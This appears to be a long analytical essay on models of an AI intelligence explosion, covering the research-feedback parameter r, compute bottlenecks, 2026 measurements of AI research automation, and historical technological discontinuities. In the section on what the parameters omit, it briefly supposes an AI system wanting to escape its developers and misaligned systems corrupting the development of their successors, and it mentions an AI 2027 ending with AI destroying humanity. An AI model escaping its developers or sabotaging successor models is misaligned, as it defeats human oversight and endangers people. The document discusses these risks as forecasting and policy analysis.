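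The simulation then moves forward in small steps. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks in the economy and in research on chips and software, and this work raises effective compute further. Davidson measured takeoff as the time to cross the gap. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross and a 100-fold gap would take two. The feedback shortens these times. Davidson gave roughly even odds that takeoff would last less than three years, and about a one-in-four chance that it would last less than one.

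Vinge expected our old models to fail around the point where machines overtake people. Davidson's simulation uses the same method before and after that point, because an AI that can do 100% of tasks is the top of a scale that starts at 20%.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson studied a narrower case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They asked whether software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware once AI did all the research. That depends mainly on whether r is above 1, and they considered sustained acceleration a realistic possibility on the evidence they had.

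Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed this with *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Their simulation draws three uncertain quantities at random: how much AI initially speeds up research, the initial value of r, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. For r, they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They estimated a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates are conditional on somebody having already built AI that can take over the research.

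In this model, r falls as software approaches its limits. Once r drops below 1, progress begins to slow, as it does on an S-curve. Here too, the modellers have to guess the ceiling.

### Computers, experiments and time

The simplest takeoff model treats research as pure thought, but in practice AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into various experiments.

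A shortage of computers would matter most if thinking can't replace experiments. Suppose both contribute equally to research, the number of chips is fixed, and AI supplies a hundred times as much thinking as before. If research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, a common assumption in economics, it rises tenfold. If the two inputs are strong complements, so that effort is their harmonic mean, it less than doubles. Under the square-root rule, doubling the software raises research effort by only 41%, so r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are below that threshold.

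But better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need by training a small model, and training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, yet researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small ones. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

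Some algorithms may also need a lot of computing power before they help at all. A study by Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays fixed, then C can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation of Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more computers every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for a different kind.

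Research takes time even with plenty of computers. Chan and colleagues note that a long training run can last three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each trip takes three months, and the first improves software by a factor of 2, the second by 4, the third by 8, and so on. After ten trips, or two and a half years, the software would be 2^55 times better. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the total is still finite on every date. Ord thinks economists' models make infinite growth look easier than it is.

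AI may also speed up some parts of research and not others, which Cunningham and colleagues say could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. For example, if training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient but leaves the other unchanged, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half. An observer who measured r during the spurt would get a high value just before progress stalled.

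### An economy in the loop

If AI systems earn more, their owners can buy more chips, which can relieve some of these shortages. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, includes this second loop. It has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and software research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. The third models the whole economy, in which people decide how much to consume and invest, and adjustment costs keep them from building everything at once.

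A user of GATE can vary how much effective compute full automation requires, or how easily automated work can replace other work, and see how output, investment and automation change. Epoch presented the model as a way to explore scenarios. Its investors plan with knowledge of how AI will develop, so they may spend far more than real investors, who don't know whether automation will be profitable. Comparing modeled and real investment is useful, but a large gap could mean either that real investors are too cautious or that the model is wrong.

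Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which AI raises income and the income pays for more chips and data. This loop applies to a single company as well as a country. They leave it out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

### The AI Futures Model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. It represents the research process in more detail than the models with a single r. In the model, AI first takes over programming and then research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. The model uses trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate when AI will take over programming. Programming labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from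 each.

In this model, improvements in taste alone can cause an explosion. If better software improves the AI's taste faster than ideas get harder to find, each round of progress takes less time, even with a fixed number of computers. This is the same balance between research supply and difficulty that r represents, but the modeller now has to estimate taste, which is harder to measure than programming.

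In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a physicist writing as titotal argues that the group's earlier timelines model had a more basic weakness. That model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured in human working time. In some of its simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes five months, this happens in 50 months whether the horizon starts at one second or one day.

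The starting point matters surprisingly little even for a finite target. This curve reaches a target of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in 34 months from a horizon of one hour and in about 42 months from a horizon of one minute. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter therefore adds only about seven months, whereas it would add nearly 30 if every doubling took five months. The forecast depends mostly on the curve's shape, which is chosen before any measurement is entered. Titotal also objected that the curve fitted the past record of time horizons poorly and that the arguments for it were weak.

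Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, and his colleagues accepted some of the criticisms and revised it, but they defended the accelerating curve. They argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one minute to two may take more. They also argued that an AI that could do every human task would have no finite horizon, since it could finish projects of any length. These arguments give a reason to expect doublings to speed up eventually, but they don't show that the acceleration has begun or that it should be 10% each time. The curve is a guess about a trend, and titotal was right that a simulation built on it looked more empirical than it was.

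The AI Futures Model made the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next an adjustable parameter. At release, its forecast for full automation of programming was a few years later than the earlier model's, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI that could do only part of the work. Within a year, the group again expected an earlier date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

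### Thorstad on growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has properly supported the growth rates that an intelligence explosion requires. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines might reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. Such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it: ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow the process, physical limits close off ways to improve, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

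Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. He says this decline is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing people with machines wouldn't stop it.

A takeoff modeller can agree with all of that. In the simple model with r = 1.2, machines face harder problems after each doubling, but they gain enough capacity to solve them in less time than the last ones. Thorstad himself notes that Davidson's and Roodman's earlier growth models include diminishing returns. His examples show that returns can decline steeply. If the feedback is too weak to overcome this decline, as in the rows of the table with r below 1, progress tapers off.

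Thorstad's argument about intelligence and computing power is weaker. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. But the study measured playing strength in Elo points, and a linear rise in Elo means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether intelligence grows linearly depends on the scale used to measure it, and nobody has found a natural scale.

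Takeoff modellers can avoid choosing a particular scale for capability. They need to know how much a more efficient algorithm raises a capability score, and how much a higher score speeds up research. Stretching the scale raises the first figure and lowers the second in proportion, so their product, the algorithm's effect on research speed, stays the same. Thorstad asks how computers could have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, as they would have if intelligence grew in step with the number of transistors on a chip. A takeoff model only has to assume that further improvements make research faster, which doesn't require intelligence to have grown that much.

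His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole can become only ten times faster. The modellers reply that AI may eventually automate the last tenth too. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three economists in which sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research can set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They also admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

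The burden of proof Thorstad describes is heaviest for the most extreme claims. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad discusses, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times more intelligent than at the start by 17.9 months, and the curve runs to infinity at 18. Chan and colleagues make a much weaker claim, because they define an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Evidence that r is above 1 for a few doublings would support their claim but barely support Bostrom's.

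### What the measurements of 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues used data on recent systems to test whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration by itself. For that, the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. They set it at 1, assuming that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year.

The other two use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A system gains an estimated 6.5 points or so, based on past models, each time its training becomes 2.7 times more efficient. The last number is how much each extra point adds to research effort, and it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to reach 1. At that rate, a gain of 6.5 points multiplies research effort by about 2.7, so effort grows just as fast as training efficiency.

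The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. (The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the two halves of the calculation don't quite match.)

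The result depends heavily on the first number, though. If algorithms have been getting ten times more efficient each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the product rises to about 1.2, so the same survey would imply that the loop can sustain itself. If Claude only doubled productivity, the product would fall to about 0.6 even with the higher return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power running AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may also have begun to grow much faster. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return is lower than past data suggest.

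Two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, discuss this estimate in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They call the estimate "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They also argue in their paper that the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them at all.

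Anthropic's own measurements point the same way. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic acknowledges in its September post that its own models made the ratings. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, also compared the company's models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the newest model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

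AI's share of the work rose to 26% very quickly, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. AI could also speed up the remaining work and do research that nobody would otherwise have attempted, but someone would have to measure those effects separately. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean the company's models improved eight times as fast.

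METR has tested the missing step more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further one-percent gain took people about 16 hours. METR then let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 of computing power. So far they have contributed little. The test is fairly hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but an AI that has been improving itself for some time will also have used up the easy ones.

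In their September paper, Chan and colleagues are more worried than Cunningham. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They agree that the productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. If r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appears, they calculate that AI progress will become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

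That calculation also depends on how fast the loop starts. In the simple model, progress becomes ten times faster after 90% of the time to infinity. For that to happen in 18 months, the first doubling has to take about 5.6 months if r is 1.9, but only 2.2 months if r is 1.2. Full automation might well provide such a fast start, since Chan and colleagues think one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But the bottleneck question applies here too, because those researchers may not have enough experiments to run.

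Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their models. Still, scientists from competing companies and universities have signed a statement identifying which assumptions matter and which evidence is mixed.

### What the parameters can't tell us

Takeoff models do move much of our ignorance into r and the bottlenecks. In the simple model, a thousandfold improvement could take anywhere from 15 months to 9,000 years across the range Davidson and Houlden used for r. That range is too wide to plan around, and the full models narrow it only by adding guesses about the starting speed and the limits of software.

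But people can investigate r, unlike an opaque wall. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish to help: how efficient their algorithms are, how they divide spending among researchers, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances come from AI. A company could also randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more computers to others, then compare their progress. If doubling the computers helped much more than doubling the researchers, that would be evidence against a software explosion. So the models have already reduced one kind of ignorance, by showing which facts would make a fast takeoff more or less likely.

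Estimates of r from past research will be less useful once AI has advanced far beyond that research. Thorstad makes this objection to Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers make proportionally better machines and cited Alan Turing as an example. One success early in computing can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of self-improvement, and past estimates can't show that r will stay the same. Suppose r is 1.5 today and falls by 0.1 each time the software becomes twice as good. After five doublings, when the software is 32 times better, r reaches 1 and progress stops accelerating. Measurements taken today might not reveal that decline. To that extent, the models still have a prediction horizon at the unknown point where r changes.

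A takeoff model also predicts a quantity, such as software efficiency or economic output, but little about what people will experience. Cunningham and colleagues show that the rest of the economy may change little even if progress in algorithms accelerates. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, but much less good at work that depends on slow or scarce data. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish ability in mathematics or hacking from general ability.

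None of these equations includes the systems' goals. Two AI systems with equal research skill would have the same S, even if one wanted to help its developers and the other wanted to escape from them. But goals could affect the speed of takeoff as well as its outcome. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems might corrupt the development of their successors. A company that discovered this would have a strong reason to slow down, as OpenBrain does in one ending of *AI 2027*.

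Governments and voters can change the parameters too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and to prepare ways to pause automated research. If a government enforced such a limit, the pace of takeoff would depend less on r than on what the government allowed. A modeller could add the limit to the equations in one line, but would still have to predict whether a government would adopt it.

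## Whether history has had breaks, and how to recognise one

Takeoff models show how AI progress could speed up abruptly. A *break*, or discontinuity, is a change in a trend that is too large or too sudden to expect from its past course. People use the word to make three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence, so whether history has had a break depends on which claim they mean.

- A single technology leapt ahead. To show this, a researcher needs a series of measurements with a clear trend and a later point far above it.
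- The whole economy moved to a faster rate of growth. The evidence has to cover total output for long enough to rule out an ordinary boom, which usually means decades.
- History changed so deeply that old regularities failed. Someone who claims this has to name a regularity, show that it used to hold and show that it stopped.

One of these can be true without the others. Nuclear weapons were an enormous leap in the power of explosives and changed what a state could hope to gain from a war, but they didn't put the economy on a faster growth path. Vinge's singularity is a claim about history as a whole, yet people often defend it with a graph of one technology.

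### Jumps in a technology's record

The research group AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 cases and 38 trends within them. The researchers measured each jump in years. They fitted the straight line or curve that best matched the record so far and worked out its rate of progress (AI Impacts, 2019). The size of the jump is the number of years the new progress would have taken at that rate, minus the years that passed. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 metres a year and the next one comes five years later and 100 metres higher, 50 years of progress has taken five years, so the jump is 45 years.

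AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021) counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years' progress, 39 of them equal to at least a hundred. Many came from records too patchy to show what to expect next. Only 20 were clear departures from an established trend. Of those, 14 were jumps of a century or more, and these occurred in 12 of the 38 trends studied (32%).

That percentage is a loose upper bound, because the researchers went looking for abrupt cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big breaks in 12 of 50 technologies. The post supposes that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%.

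*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the largest clear jumps. The most extreme is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump AI Impacts equates with about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Some of the other jumps owe a lot to the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time for a short message from over a week to less than a day. But it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Similarly, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. The Royal Navy's largest ships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, however, which ran to infinity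 in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (Shipbuilders then took about forty years to build anything larger.)

A break can also be predictable. An unpowered missile can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at roughly 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast a huge jump in weapon speed once rockets had the range.

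Important events can also leave no jump. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the present era of AI by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. The rating of the best chess program never jumped ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. In other cases the lasting change was in the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discoveries of the late 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

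### The faster trend since 2024

The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index seem to show a change of rate too. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%.

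The estimates are imprecise because there are so few data points. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times for the speed-up and between March 2023 and August 2024 for its date. The bent line fit the data better than a single straight line in 80 to 90% of the resamples, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, after the whole range of likely dates for the change. The rule that the two lines must meet probably explains the mismatch. In Epoch's later figures, the line for reasoning models starts nearly 5 points above the line for older models and gains about 8 points a year on it. Extended backwards, the lines meet about seven months before September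 2024.

Epoch's first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, and a smooth upward curve might have fitted just as well. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight curves, including one that reaches infinity on a finite date, by fitting each to the early data and scoring its forecast of the next six months. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. Several accelerating curves came close, however, so the data available in April couldn't show whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models. The other three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress may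 have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

The faster trend has held fairly well since then. Epoch's original data ended in December 2025, when the record stood at 155.1 on the current version of the index. By 9 June 2026 the record had reached 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year. Epoch's data of 1 September contain no higher score, but a twelve-week pause is not unusual, since the record stood still for fifteen weeks in early 2025. A straight line with a slope of 14 points a year fits the whole period since September 2024. Epoch also published a testable forecast that a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 should score between about 166 and 176.

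The arrival of reasoning models falls far short of a break by AI Impacts' standard, which requires an advance to come ten years early. OpenAI's o1-mini beat a twelve-week-old record by 6.6 points, nearly ten months of progress at the old rate, so it came about seven months early. The faster rate of progress matters more. If it lasts a decade, AI will have made about 18 years of progress at the old rate without any single large jump. The index has no natural unit, though, so faster gains in points are not necessarily faster gains in anything we would recognise as intelligence.

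There may have been another acceleration since. Globaia reports that METR, in a 5 November 2026 assessment, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models, and METR warns that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The claim also concerns only one company, so it needs to be confirmed on models that outsiders can test.

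### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the economy's long history as periods of steady exponential growth with breaks between them, rather than as a single accelerating curve. Hanson fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple model | Doubling time, preferred model |
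|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | None needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple model adds the exponentials together. Hanson prefers a model that also lets one growth mode replace another suddenly or gradually, and therefore doesn't need a separate mode for early industry.

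Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that the next break would resemble the earlier ones. In his preferred model, growth became roughly 150 times faster from brains to hunting, 250 times faster from hunting to farming and 140 times faster from farming to industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slow end of that range, the economy would be several million times larger after a year. The simple model gives a wider range of doubling times, from under three weeks to four years.

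The date is much less certain. If each mode lasts until the economy has grown by about as much as it did in an earlier one, the simple model gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. The preferred model gives 1976 or 1996, but no new mode began then. Counting growth in a different way moves the preferred model's dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson also tested what someone could have forecast in 1900 for the growth of output over the twentieth century. The simple model gives 35-fold growth and the preferred model gives 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

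This is thin evidence for such a dramatic conclusion. It rests on three speed-ups, one of them in brains rather than output, and the early figures are partly guesses. Hanson explained the gap between the preferred model's 6.3-year doubling time and the 15-year doubling time of his own day by saying that the economy was in the middle of a long transition. If so, growth should have kept speeding up, but the latest doubling took 19 years. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that we can't be very sure of such patterns, though he thinks we would be crazy to ignore them.

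His simulation of the next break also shows how little warning the economic statistics might give. It assumes that the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. Growth of 3% would become 3.18%, a change smaller than many routine revisions of the figures. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

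### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs that such a break was coming. He defined a singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. The two inputs in his model are labour, which grows slowly if at all, and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly.

What happens depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarcity of labour holds everything back and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is above 1, information capital takes over more and more of production, including the production of further information capital. The growth rate then approaches

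h + s × c × e^(ht),

where s is the share of output that people save, c is a constant, h is the yearly rate at which information capital improves and t is time. (Here e is the number 2.718.) Growth keeps accelerating without limit, but output stays finite on every date. In a simulation with h at 10% and an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived signs to look for and checked them, mostly against American data up to about 2015.

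| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| The elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No: the ratio has been falling slowly |
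| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but it would need more than a century to dominate |
| Official statistics are missing a boom in productivity | No: industries that use information technology show no sign of one |

In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, which is slightly harsher than Nordhaus's own verdict. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* asks whether the tests help predict when advanced AI will arrive. They probably help little, because the data end before the current generation of AI and growth in Nordhaus's own simulation looks ordinary for decades before it accelerates. His distant dates also come from extending slow trends in a straight line. He assumed that capital's share of income would keep rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, as it had since 2000, so his dates for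 a break in growth assume no break in the share. The tests do show that no economic singularity was under way by 2015, which counts against the view that computers had already started one.

More recent work makes the productivity result look worse for believers. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by a constant amount across countries and periods. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage. If productivity stands at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% now but only by 1% once it reaches 200. Against that baseline, even a century of steady 2% growth would count as an acceleration. As with the *Great Eastern*, two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a break occurred.

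### What people could foresee of industry

The industrial revolution is the best candidate for a break in history as a whole, and at least one important regularity did fail. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that growing populations would absorb any gains in food production and keep most people poor. This fit the previous thousands of years quite well. But over the following century, incomes in the industrial countries rose well above subsistence, and a forecast of the world of 1950 based on his rule would have been badly wrong.

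Other regularities survived, since scarce goods still cost more, governments still borrowed to fight wars, and most people still worked for a living. A forecaster in 1800 who relied on these would have done reasonably well. So even the largest break of the past thousand years made only some predictions useless, far fewer than Vinge's opaque wall would.

Contemporaries also had a clue to the coming pace of change. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals had been doubling about every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. The economy later grew almost as fast as the journals had. He suggests that a new growth mode may exist on a small scale inside the old economy long before it affects total growth. But somebody in 1750 could hardly have known to count journals, because many activities grow quickly for a while and nearly all of them slow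 down.

By the early twentieth century the acceleration was easier to see. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling of coal extraction into a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. He was right to expect rapid change, but he overestimated the acceleration and couldn't use his law to predict what the change would consist of.

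### Electricity, industry or the first humans

Forecasts of AI's effects depend heavily on which past event people compare it with. Fisher and Severini argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change rather than about the machines. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and find that the two groups differ over the right time frame for predictions and the shape of long-run progress.

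If AI resembles electricity, it will probably change almost everything people do without changing the growth rate much. Hanson treats this as the normal case in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. He writes that most big changes belong to an existing growth mode, and that the few that raised the growth rate "can be counted on the fingers of one hand". If AI resembles the industrial revolution, growth should become many times faster, though over several generations. The comparison with the first humans is more extreme, because it treats AI as a new kind of mind rather than a new tool for human minds.

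Even if we accept Hanson's growth modes as the right comparison, the odds of another break depend on how we measure time. Two changes of mode in two million years give a 1-in-10,000 chance of one in any given century. But if we measure time by how often the economy has doubled, hunting lasted nine doublings and farming seven and a half, while industry has already had a bit over nine. By that measure, the next change is due.

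It is more useful to ask which feature of the past event produced its effect, and whether AI shares it. Nordhaus gives a good reason to doubt the comparison with electricity. Steam and electricity multiplied human work, while a superintelligence would replace the intelligence that guides that work. Cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes any limit on output per pilot. The comparison with electricity might still hold for a long time, because as long as an aircraft needs even one pilot, for technical or legal reasons, the number of pilots limits how many aircraft can fly.

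### From capability to society

Electric motors were available for decades before most factories rearranged their machines to make good use of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society in a similar way. They divide this into four stages: researchers improve a model's abilities, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and improving the model does little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. On this account, AI's abilities could improve suddenly while the economy grew much as before.

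Their recent example from AI is that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. Then OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to reason, and use rose dramatically. This supports their point that an ability can go unused, but it also shows that a change to a product can remove some delays very quickly.

They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view, because it concerns AI's impact. That is consistent, but it means that no result on Epoch's index could count against their view. The evidence has to come from how quickly people and organisations adopt AI, which they admit observers measure badly.

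Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that he was surprised Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed AI systems improving AI, which he considers central. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt a new system, but an intelligence explosion could begin with a single user, the company that built it, as in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his reply and answer that AI improving AI won't lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system and a better design can't remove them. This is convincing for deployment, where laws and habits matter. Inside an AI company, the main outside bottlenecks are computers and the time experiments take, and takeoff models give different estimates of how much these would slow progress.

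Alexander also rejected Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so we have no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology. They think good teams with fairly simple software already get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow. Alexander is right that evolution doesn't guarantee people are near the limit, but a better brain won't help much if most of the remaining error comes from events that nobody has data on. A long series of forecasts by people and machines could show who is right.

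Both sides could also be partly right about diffusion. Suppose one laboratory's systems made ten years of progress in a year, while airports and hospitals carried on as usual. That would be a break in a technical series without a break in economic growth, at least at first. How long growth stayed normal would depend partly on whether the new systems could replace old software, train staff and do the other work of adoption themselves, unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them.

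## How forecasts of transformative AI handle the horizon, and how they have scored

Forecasters of transformative AI can predict when AI will gain some ability, the size of an effect such as economic growth, or a sequence of events. A forecast of a date can stop at the prediction horizon, because someone can say when machines will outdo every human researcher without saying what happens next. A forecast of size or sequence usually has to go further. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as something that constrains our expectation of the future. On that definition, a forecast that stretches to 2050 may predict less than one that ends next year.

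### A date, a size and a story

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most closely watched dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company reaches this milestone when it would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team in the world working without AI. An outsider could learn that this had happened without understanding anything the automated researchers discovered. The group's January 2026 forecast similarly gave no date for what might follow superintelligence, which it put at 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). One ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, had AI destroying humanity by the middle of 2030.

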